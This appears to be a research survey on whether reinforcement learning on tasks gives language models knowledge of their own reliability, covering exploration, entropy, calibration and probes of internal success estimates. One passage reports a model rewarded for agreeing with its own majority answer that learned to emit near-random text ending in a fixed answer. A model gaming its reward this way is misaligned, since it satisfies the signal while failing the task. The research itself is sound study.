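No published study appears to compare how well a model and an outsider predict the model's behavior both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and a study by G. and Lindsey followed Olmo models through their training stages, but tested other abilities. A study could give the checkpoints from before and after RLVR the same short training in self-prediction, and train an outsider on each checkpoint's behavior. If the model's accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent between the checkpoints while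 the outsider's rose from 35 to 45, the model would have become more predictable, but its advantage would still be 10 points. Only an increase in that advantage would suggest that RLVR had added to the model's self-knowledge.

Most of the evidence so far concerns training whose labels or rewards describe the model itself. Such training creates strong pressure to predict oneself, but the gains are narrow or equally available to an outsider. Ordinary task rewards create at most indirect pressure. The models that Binder and colleagues tested had already been through post-training, yet before finetuning they did only about as well as guessing the most common answer. The frontier models in *Strangers to Themselves*, which have presumably had extensive reinforcement learning, showed no detectable advantage over smaller models in describing themselves. That comparison was too imprecise to rule out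 a small advantage.

This is moderate evidence against the view that ordinary rewards give models much self-knowledge they can report, but weak evidence about self-models that affect a model's choices without appearing in its answers. Most of these tests also concern behavior that task rewards have little to do with, such as giving in to users. Accuracy by exam subject is the closest to what task rewards measure, and other models' average results had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's own. A model could therefore learn most of what it needs to know about its chances in each subject from how hard the subject is for models in general. None of these studies tested whether models can predict finer differences, such as whether their own division is more reliable than a longer method.

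## Whether exploration needs self-knowledge

A model that learns by imitation is given its training data. Even if it gives the right next word a probability of one in a thousand, the document still contains that word, and the update makes it more likely. A model that trains on its own outputs learns about a method only by using it. In the two-route example, training found the better route because the model already took it 20 percent of the time. If the model had taken it once in 100,000 attempts, the run might have ended before that route produced a success that could be rewarded.

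Getting such examples is the problem of exploration, and self-knowledge might help here too. A learner with accurate information about its default behavior and where it is uncertain could choose what to try next instead of relying on chance.

### Groups without a signal

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, those with at least one success and one failure. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

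$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts per problem, this gives:

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |

*DRIFT* (2026), a training method that treats problems differently according to difficulty, uses this calculation to define medium difficulty. A problem counts as medium if at least 80 percent of its groups would be mixed, which is true for pass rates from 20 to 80 percent, the range Lambert reports as common.

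*Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates how many attempts at a problem it takes to get any signal. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the average is 3. At 1 percent, the average is 100, and a 90 percent chance of a signal takes 229 attempts. The paper warns against dropping hard problems, because a model often learns the most from turning failures into successes.

Knowing the pass rates can therefore save a lot of computation. Suppose a model solves a tenth of the available problems half the time and the rest 1 percent of the time. If it practices on 100 problems chosen at random, with eight attempts at each, about 17 of the groups of attempts will include both successes and failures. If it can pick out 100 problems that it solves half the time, about 99 of the groups will include both.

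### Curiosity and learning progress

Researchers built agents that use this kind of knowledge long before large language models existed. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to each action. An earlier design had rewarded the agent for reaching situations that the world model predicted badly. Such an agent can get stuck on noise, such as coin flips, which stay unpredictable however many it sees.

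Schmidhuber added a confidence module that learns to predict the world model's errors, and rewarded the agent for changes in that estimate. Suppose the expected error stays at 0.5 in one place and falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in another. Rewarding improvement steers the agent to the second place, whereas rewarding error would steer it to the first. In a simulated world with 100 states and partly random responses, this method reduced the world model's error up to ten times faster than random search.

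Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, applied the idea to a simulated robot in a room with a toy. The toy moved at random when the robot made sounds in one range of frequencies, stood still for a second range and jumped to the robot for a third. The robot predicted its distance from the toy and chose actions by how fast it expected its predictions to improve. It began with the sounds that made the toy jump to it, which were easiest to learn. When its predictions stopped improving, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, where the distance depended on how it drove its wheels. It spent little time on the sounds that made the toy move at random.

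Their first definition of progress had a loophole. A robot could bump into walls, where its predictions were poor, and then stand still, where they were good, and the drop in error would count as learning. They closed it by comparing errors only between similar situations. For each kind of situation i, progress became

$$LP_i(t) = -\big(\bar{E}_i(t) - \bar{E}_i(t-150)\big)$$

where Ē_i is the average of the last 150 prediction errors in that kind of situation.

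Both agents have a self-model by the working definition, because an estimate of their own reliability affects what they do. But their designers built the self-model in. Oudeyer and Kaplan's final version did not need a second network to predict the robot's errors, because a running average for each kind of situation worked well enough. A program outside the learner could also keep such averages.

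### Leaving exploration to the trainer

Standard training of language models does keep such records outside the model. *BOTS* (2025) maintains an estimate of the model's success rate on each task, updates it by Bayes' rule and uses it to select tasks. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a separate statistical model to predict the success rate on each prompt, then divides a fixed number of attempts among the prompts. In *Know When to Explore* (2025), the training program measures how often the current model solves a problem and adjusts the reward accordingly. On hard problems, it penalizes certainty to encourage the model to try something else.

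A model's attempts at the same problem differ because its outputs are sampled randomly. The model does not need to represent its own uncertainty, since spread-out probabilities are enough to make the attempts vary.

The objective also gives a model little reason to explore on purpose. Suppose one attempt in a group tests an unfamiliar method and fails, while another succeeds in the usual way. The failed attempt gets a negative advantage, however useful the method might have become with practice, because the policy gradient has no term for an attempt's value to later updates. Within a single attempt, however, an agent can run a quick test and use the result to choose a method, so knowing where it is unsure could raise its reward.

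Sampling noise rarely produces a plan that requires several unlikely choices in a row, though. If a plan requires five such choices, and the model makes each one 10 percent of the time, the plan will turn up on average once in 100,000 attempts. Kim and Lee's ideal agent can rely on random moves because it has unlimited time. A model that recognized its usual plan and deliberately tried another could find the alternative much sooner, but only if it had some reason to depart from its usual plan.

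### Counting the successes a new habit needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a useful action can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They built a text game in which obstacles block the way out of a room. One obstacle might be a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. In most games the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing, but in a few the lock has changed and only the hammer works. When the key fails, the game gives the same message whether or not the lock has changed.

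If 5 percent of locks have changed, an ideal player's belief that this one has changed rises to 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. With one try left, the hammer is the better choice when that belief is above 44 percent, so the player should switch after two failures.

The team trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that switched tools with a probability equal to this belief. The models learned to switch about as often as the player did, 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. GRPO then widened the gap, to 10 percent after one failure, when switching was too early, and 77 percent after two.

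To make switching rare, the team had most of the training games produced by a different player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, training kept rewarding the key, which cut the small probability the model gave the hammer by a quarter to a half.

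The team tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Near the boundary, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

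The best predictor of success was the expected number of winning groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If q_i is the chance that a single attempt at problem i does so, G is the group size and each problem comes up r times, this number is

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^G\big)$$

A run with about 35 winning groups had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was one in ten with 10 winning groups and nine in ten with 80. The total number of attempts was a worse predictor of whether a run learned to switch, because a second winner in the same group adds little. Nine of ten runs learned to switch with 102,400 attempts in groups of 4, but only one of ten did with the same number of attempts in groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that learned to switch from one of ten to all ten. Splitting a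 fixed budget into eight fresh starts reduced it from nine to three.

Counting winning groups also predicted how often runs would learn a switch that had seemed unlearnable. When the team gave runs at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 learned it, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. This count also worked best under twelve changes to the method and for models from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, but the number of winning groups required varied, so the figure of 35 applies only to this game and training setup. The team could not repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 7B because the model did not play whole games reliably enough.

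*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on luck in a model with 1 billion parameters. GRPO could raise accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent in a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, but some runs from early checkpoints did not improve.

These experiments show how deliberate exploration could reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a model makes a winning switch once in 1,000 attempts. In groups of 4, it would need about 35,000 attempts to get 35 groups with at least one win. If it noticed that it nearly always repeats the same action, and tried others often enough to make a winning switch once in 100 attempts, it would need about 3,600. But the models in the game learned without this self-knowledge once they had enough attempts, and a developer could get the same reduction by changing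 the prompts or the sampling. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated q_i themselves from the models' probabilities, so the models did not have to know it.

### Growing certain and losing variety

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety it depends on. If a model chooses a token 90 percent of the time and training raises this to 95, the entropy of a choice between two tokens falls from 0.33 to 0.20 nats. If training instead raises the rarer token from 10 to 20 percent, the entropy rises to 0.50. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate rule for the change:

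$$\Delta H \;\propto\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\,\big]$$

A(a) is the advantage of token a, and L(a) is its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls when the model already favors the tokens with high advantages. This is usually the case for a pretrained model, which tends to give better answers more probability.

In their experiments with Qwen3 models, GRPO removed nearly 90 percent of the entropy, while a strictly on-policy method removed considerably less. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training generally ended with higher test accuracy, especially on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates apps. The team also trained models on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO did poorly on the second task.

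Some of the loss came from rounding errors. With the common 16-bit number format, these errors made GRPO's limit on increases in a token's probability take effect too early and its limit on decreases too late, which held back rare tokens. For one variant of GRPO, fixing this and switching to a more precise format made entropy rise instead of collapse. The team's other remedies reduce the advantage of likely tokens or loosen the limit on increases whenever entropy falls below its starting level. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) lets developers set a schedule for entropy, as they do for the learning rate. So on-policy training does not have to make a model certain of its outputs.

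Losing entropy is also not always harmful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent that stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that falling entropy can mean a model makes fewer errors, varies its wording less or has lost some of its correct methods. The paper calls a collapse harmful only if the model loses distinct correct methods and also does worse on unfamiliar problems or when allowed many attempts. Losing a method matters because, by the same arithmetic as before, a method the model rarely uses is missing from most groups. A method it uses 20 percent of the time appears in 83 percent of groups of eight, while one it uses 1 percent of the time appears in 8 percent.

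Bansal and colleagues tested for such a loss by measuring how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct. When reinforcement learning followed supervised finetuning, this rate fell even as the accuracy of single attempts rose. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, both rose. They suggest that finetuning, rather than reinforcement learning, constrains exploration. Their model was small and the tests were in mathematics, but the result is evidence against the idea that training a model on its own outputs inherently reduces variety.

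A model's certainty is also a poor guide to what it still has to learn. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a mathematics model for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers. At first, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but on the largest set of problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text, with very high entropy, followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the question.

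### Letting a model choose its own tasks

If a model chooses its own training tasks, an estimate of its ability can affect what it learns, but not every such method relies on the model's own estimate. *D²Evo* (2026) again uses a measurement instead. It trains one model to write problems and another to solve them, and rewards the first when the solver's pass rate falls in a middle range.

In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a short program as a task, predicts how many of its eight attempts to work out the program's output will succeed, and then makes the attempts. The reward for writing the task is 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual success rates, plus a bonus for using the right format. When every attempt fails, the method may request a solution from a stronger model, and is more likely to do so if the task looks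 unfamiliar and the predicted success rate was low.

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was bad at these predictions before training. Its scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 53.8 percent during training, but that comparison does not isolate the contribution of self-prediction. The prediction reward creates direct pressure for self-knowledge, but it also slightly favors tasks that are too easy or impossible. Correctly predicting eight successes on a trivial task earns the full 1 point for accuracy. On a task that the model solves exactly half the time, chance limits even the best possible prediction to about 0.86 on average.

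*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its agent only for success at the task and used predictions of success to choose the next goal. The agent was a language model with 248 million parameters, acting in a text world called Little-Zoo. It could pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores and feed grown herbivores to young carnivores. Of 25,000 goals, 80 percent were impossible, for example because there was no water in the scene. Only 0.1 percent involved growing a carnivore, which takes at least ten actions.

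A small network reads the language model's activations for a goal g and estimates the chance of success, C(g). It trains on the outcomes of the agent's last 5,000 attempts. The method also keeps older versions of this predictor and measures learning progress as the absolute change in the estimate:

$$\text{ALP}(g) = \big|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\,\big|$$

If the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.6, its progress is 0.4. Progress is about zero both for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it can never reach. The share of goals the agent picks at random shrinks from 100 to 20 percent, and it picks the rest in proportion to their progress.

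After 500,000 attempts, this was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90 percent on every kind of goal. Choosing goals at random fell short, as did keeping a separate record for each goal. Each goal gets only about 20 attempts on average, so separate records contain little information, whereas the predictor can apply what it learns about one goal to similar ones. On goals left out of training, the predictor's average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for separate records, which contain no data on new goals. A method that kept records for expert-defined groups of goals had an error of 0.09 and learned faster, largely because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group.

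Gaven and colleagues then varied which activations the predictor used. They trained small adapters on top of the frozen language model and repeated each version eight times:

| Activations available to the predictor | Hardest goals the agent mastered |
|---|---|
| From its own adapter, separate from the policy's | Growing carnivores |
| From an adapter trained for both the policy and the predictor | Growing herbivores |
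| From an adapter trained only for the policy | Growing herbivores |
| From the original model, without an adapter | Growing plants |

The agent did better when the predictor used the policy's adapter than when it used the original model. Training the policy had apparently made information about success easier to read from the activations, even though the adapter was not trained to supply it to the predictor. However, the adapter also learned to estimate future reward, which is part of the agent's training algorithm but not of GRPO. The algorithm also reused old attempts, so the training was not strictly on-policy.

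Much of the predictor's task was to learn which goals are impossible for any agent. But progress depends on how this particular agent is changing, so the estimate contained some information about the agent itself. The policy never had to use this information, because a separate rule chose the goals. The agent also learned the most when the predictor had its own adapter, so knowledge of the agent's competence was useful for exploration without being part of the policy.

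## Internal estimates of success and what models can say about them

An agent can improve without its policy representing its chances of success, as long as something else chooses its goals. More generally, a policy in reinforcement learning must identify its best option to choose well, but it doesn't need to estimate how good any option is. If a trained model does contain an estimate of its own success, the reward for choosing well does not directly explain it.

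### Choices depend on differences in value

The clearest case is a version of reinforcement learning that also pays the policy for keeping its choices varied. The best policy under this objective satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

where Q\*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, V\*(s) is the value of the situation as a whole, and the temperature τ sets how much variety is worth. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a model can choose between two methods with values of 0.9 and 0.8. The difference of 0.1 makes the first method 2.7 times as likely as the second, so the model chooses it 73 percent of the time. If the values were only 0.2 and 0.1, the model would still choose the first method 73 percent of the time. Adding a constant to every Q adds the same constant to V, and the probabilities stay the same.

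*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) cites this equation as a reason to expect capable models to encode value. Taken literally, the equation requires only that a model encode differences in value. A network could compute both values and subtract one from the other, or it could learn the difference directly without computing either value.

Subtracting the group mean in GRPO has a similar effect. If a model succeeds in two of eight attempts at one problem and six of eight at another, its advantages add up to zero on both. Their sizes depend on the success rate, but the update only makes some attempts at a problem more likely than others. Adding a point to the reward for all eight attempts would leave the advantages unchanged.

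PPO estimates the overall level of success in a separate value network, also called the critic. The finished model can run without the critic. In some implementations the critic shares layers with the policy, so training it could leave an estimate of success in those layers. GRPO has no critic, so it can't leave an estimate in the policy this way.

A policy's chance of success affects its choice when one option has a fixed payoff, such as declining to answer when errors lose points. Ordinary RLVR has no such penalty, so a policy trained this way doesn't need to encode its chance of success, though it may do so anyway.

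### Neurons that predict success

Researchers grade estimates of success in two main ways. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. It sorts N answers into groups B_m by confidence, compares each group's accuracy a with its average confidence c, and averages the gaps:

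$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|a(B_m) - c(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives confidence scores of 0.98 and 0.94 to two correct answers, and 0.96 and 0.90 to two wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.75. We can compute ECE by putting the two highest scores in one group and the two lowest in another. The groups have average confidence 0.97 and 0.92, but only half the answers in each are correct, so ECE is about 0.45. Halving all four scores would reduce ECE to about 0.03 and leave AUROC at 0.75.

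Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict success from a language model's activations at one layer. They trained it to make its prediction at each token match its prediction at the next, and its last prediction match the actual reward. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. With fewer than 1 percent left, the network predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, by analogy with neurons in animals that represent the value of a stimulus.

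Before the model writes anything, these value neurons predict success only moderately well. Across four models and two sets of problems, their AUROC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both sets. By the end of the answer, the neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

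To find out whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set 1 percent of the activations in a single layer to zero. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR, which normally solves 75.2 percent of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Layer changed | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
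| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Zeroing the value neurons hurt reasoning more than factual recall. In layer 2, it cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0 to 52.8 percent. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 points on another.

Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. Probes trained on different samples might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing neurons with such large activations could disrupt the network regardless of what they represent. The experiment also tests only whether the model can still solve problems, which doesn't show whether it uses an estimate of success to do so. A more direct test would raise or lower the estimate without erasing it, then see whether the model switched methods, checked its work or stopped earlier.

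Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track changes in the chance of success. They divided solutions into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success at each break by having the model finish the solution several times. If 30 percent of the continuations succeed before a paragraph and 80 percent after it, the change is +0.5. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change a temporal-difference error. Dopamine neurons in animals signal a similar quantity, so Xu and colleagues call the neurons they found dopamine neurons. One of these neurons peaked when a model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Three models solved 72.3 percent of MATH500 on average when a probe for these changes chose each next paragraph from four candidates, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random.

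If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the change in value across a paragraph is the paragraph's Q minus the V of the point before it. The dopamine neurons therefore encode the kind of difference that a policy needs. A policy can do without the level of value, which the value neurons encode. However, the dopamine signal appears only after the model has written the paragraph, so it could help the model react to a mistake but not avoid it.

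### Estimates before and during an answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than difficulty ratings from human students did, also varied how much the model reasoned. They trained probes to predict, before the answer began, whether the most common of five answers would be correct:

| Reasoning effort | Correct | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe |
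|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but a linear probe predicted its success less well. Lugoloobi and colleagues infer from the nonlinear probe that the information is still there at high effort, in a form that is harder to read. This fits less well with another of their tests, in which the probes predicted the model's success rate on competition problems. At high effort, the nonlinear probe's rank correlation was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear one. Longer reasoning may also make the outcome harder to predict, because the outcome depends on more text that the model has yet to write.

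GPT-OSS-20B does not seem to use its estimate of success to decide how long to reason. It reasoned longer on problems that people find harder, even among problems it solved reliably.

Models also don't use some of the information that builds up during reasoning, and can keep going after their activations indicate that an answer is right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probed models' activations at each intermediate answer to predict whether it was correct. AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems. Stopping a model once the probe's confidence was high enough reduced the text it generated by up to 24 percent without lowering accuracy.

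Researchers disagree about how much of the early signal reflects question difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* reports a signal within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after balancing for question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the models' activations added little to what question difficulty already predicted, but they helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

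### Confidence after reinforcement learning

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) notes that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence a model states. If the model states its confidence after its answer, the answer has already determined the reward, so the average update to the confidence is zero. Any systematic change in stated confidence must come from updates to the rest of the text, which change the same parameters.

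Such changes do occur. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This appears to be confidence computed from token probabilities, because the calibration figures reported with it match the paper's results for that measure. The paper also measured stated confidence. These are the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

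| | Correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both measures, but the model was overconfident, so higher accuracy would have reduced ECE even if confidence had stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points while ECE for stated confidence fell by only 6, which implies that average stated confidence rose from about 90 to about 95 percent. Stated confidence also became less informative, with an AUROC close to chance.

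Ma and colleagues call overconfidence a structural consequence of this training. They argue that, without an entropy bonus, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on a single correct answer. That policy is optimal, but so is one that spreads all its probability over several correct answers, because it earns the same reward. Maximizing reward therefore doesn't require the policy to settle on one answer, which fits the finding by Petrenko and colleagues that details of the algorithm determine how much entropy remains.

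Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of poor stated confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that models state only a handful of confidence values, so correct and wrong answers often get the same one. This was already true of the model before reinforcement learning.

A model's stated confidence may also reflect whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know", a step it had not been told about when it stated its confidence. Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, confidence stated on a ten-level scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness.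 The median difference in AUROC was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer options.

The model might withhold every answer whose confidence is below some threshold. Confidence would then predict the decision to withhold better than it predicted correctness, even if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities explained. The rest still predicted the decision but predicted correctness barely better than chance. In two Gemma models, the activations just after the answer encoded the later decision, mostly in a different direction from correctness. Adding a stated-confidence direction to Gemma 4's activations changed how often it withheld its answers.

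Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence expresses its readiness to commit to an answer. This readiness is a self-model under the working definition, but it is mostly not an estimate of success. Earlier experiments in which models declined questions could have measured the same readiness, so they are evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that the models declined questions they would have got wrong.

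### Putting a probe's estimate into words

A better estimate can exist in the same model. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, had two reasoning models answer factual questions and state their confidence. They trained a linear probe to predict correctness from the activations between the reasoning and the answer, using only questions from a dataset called TriviaQA. The probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

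| Questions | Correct | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe had the advantage of training on 10,000 questions with known answers. Xi and colleagues tested how much such data could improve stated confidence by rescaling it with TriviaQA results. Rescaling lowered its ECE on TriviaQA to 0.013, slightly below the probe's, but on the other three datasets its ECE averaged 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The activations therefore contained information that the stated numbers lacked.

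They then taught a model to state the probe's estimate. They had the reasoning model answer the training questions, replaced each confidence number in its text with the probe's score, and finetuned the pretrained version of the same model on the edited text. On the three datasets left out of training, ECE averaged 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original reasoning model. When they finetuned on the text with its original numbers, ECE was still 0.522. Supervised finetuning can therefore teach a model to state most of this estimate without a reward for calibration.

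Xi and colleagues also tried labeling each question with the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. These labels estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe's scores did, but they led to a higher ECE of 0.227 on the other datasets. The proposed explanation is that a model can learn the probe's scores from information in its own activations, but can only memorize the remaining variation in the measured shares. This fits the bit count, in which connecting an existing signal to the output takes far less information than storing a list of known facts.

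The probe is much better at predicting which questions Qwen can answer than at identifying which of Qwen's answers to a question is right. Among sampled answers to the same TriviaQA question, AUROC was only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest score worked about as well as choosing the most common one. The probe also misses consistent errors. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of option order, the probe's confidence was still 0.67.

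### Whether reinforcement learning created the estimates

Xu and colleagues compared two models trained with RLVR from the same pretrained Qwen model. The two models' value neurons overlapped more than expected by chance. The simplest explanation is that both models inherited the shared neurons from pretraining, although similar training could also have strengthened the same neurons in both.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how pretraining could produce an estimate of this kind. They sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 70 of 100 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70 percent. Suppose the top answer is right only 60 percent of the time when the confidence is 70 percent. The model could then reduce its pretraining loss by moving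 some probability away from its top answer on such questions. To do this, it would have to adjust even its first-token probabilities according to how likely it is to end up at each answer, so it would need to predict its own answer before writing it.

They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. If they are right, imitation itself creates some pressure for self-prediction. But this pressure does not depend on the model acting on its outputs, because the answer it predicts is its own best guess at how another writer would continue.

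The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated, which Nakkiran and colleagues attribute to instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated either, as the theory predicts for a model that cannot tell in advance which answer its reasoning will reach. These tests measure the distribution of a model's answers, so a model with further training could fail them and still have an accurate internal estimate of success.

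In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1's training recipe to train a model on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, stopped the model from verifying its answers. The team found similar verification components in the model as it was before this training.

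Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and trained a new probe at each checkpoint to detect them. For the main type of error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend, while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent. To check the method, they also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones, which reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance during the reasoning. The lack of a trend in error detection suggests that RLVR did not improve the model's internal detection of errors. However, the gain in accuracy was small, the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, and detecting an inserted error is different from estimating one's own chance of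 success.

Zhang and colleagues did find that a probe predicted correctness much better in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on long reasoning than in the standard chat version. But the reasoning version had learned by supervised finetuning on text from DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning of its own. It also wrote long solutions that often included checks, while the chat version wrote short ones. Long reasoning may simply give a probe more evidence, regardless of how the model was trained to write it.

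A fixed probe, trained only on the original model, can exaggerate how much information later checkpoints have lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how well probes could read information supplied in the prompt. During GRPO on programming tasks, the fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Information can also remain in a model whose output is poor. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a fixed probe could still read the internal state of models that reinforcement learning had taught to give the same verdict every time.

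In a more controlled comparison, Xi and colleagues finetuned both the pretrained Qwen model and the finished reasoning model on the same text with the probe's scores. On the datasets left out of training, ECE was 0.113 for the pretrained model and 0.135 for the reasoning model. For a Ministral model, the figures were 0.140 and 0.142. Post-training had given neither reasoning model an advantage in learning to state these estimates. Because the scores came from the finished models' activations, the result shows that a pretrained model can learn to make such estimates, but not that it already made them before finetuning.

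The estimates' strengths and weaknesses also suggest that outcome rewards did not produce them. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so an estimate it produced should be good at telling better attempts from worse ones. The probes on factual questions distinguished questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but were weak at comparing answers to the same question. A general estimate of a question's familiarity or difficulty, learned in pretraining, would produce this pattern. The argument is weaker for mathematics, where the dopamine neurons did help to choose between next steps. Comparing answers to the same question may also be harder than comparing questions, however the model was trained.

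## Tool use and delegation as tests of a model's knowledge of its reliability

Ordinary RLVR gives a model few decisions that depend on its chance of success. But a model that can use a calculator, search the web or hand the problem to another model has to decide whether to rely on its own answer. The better choice depends on how likely that answer is to be right, so two models with the same question and the same calculator should sometimes choose differently.

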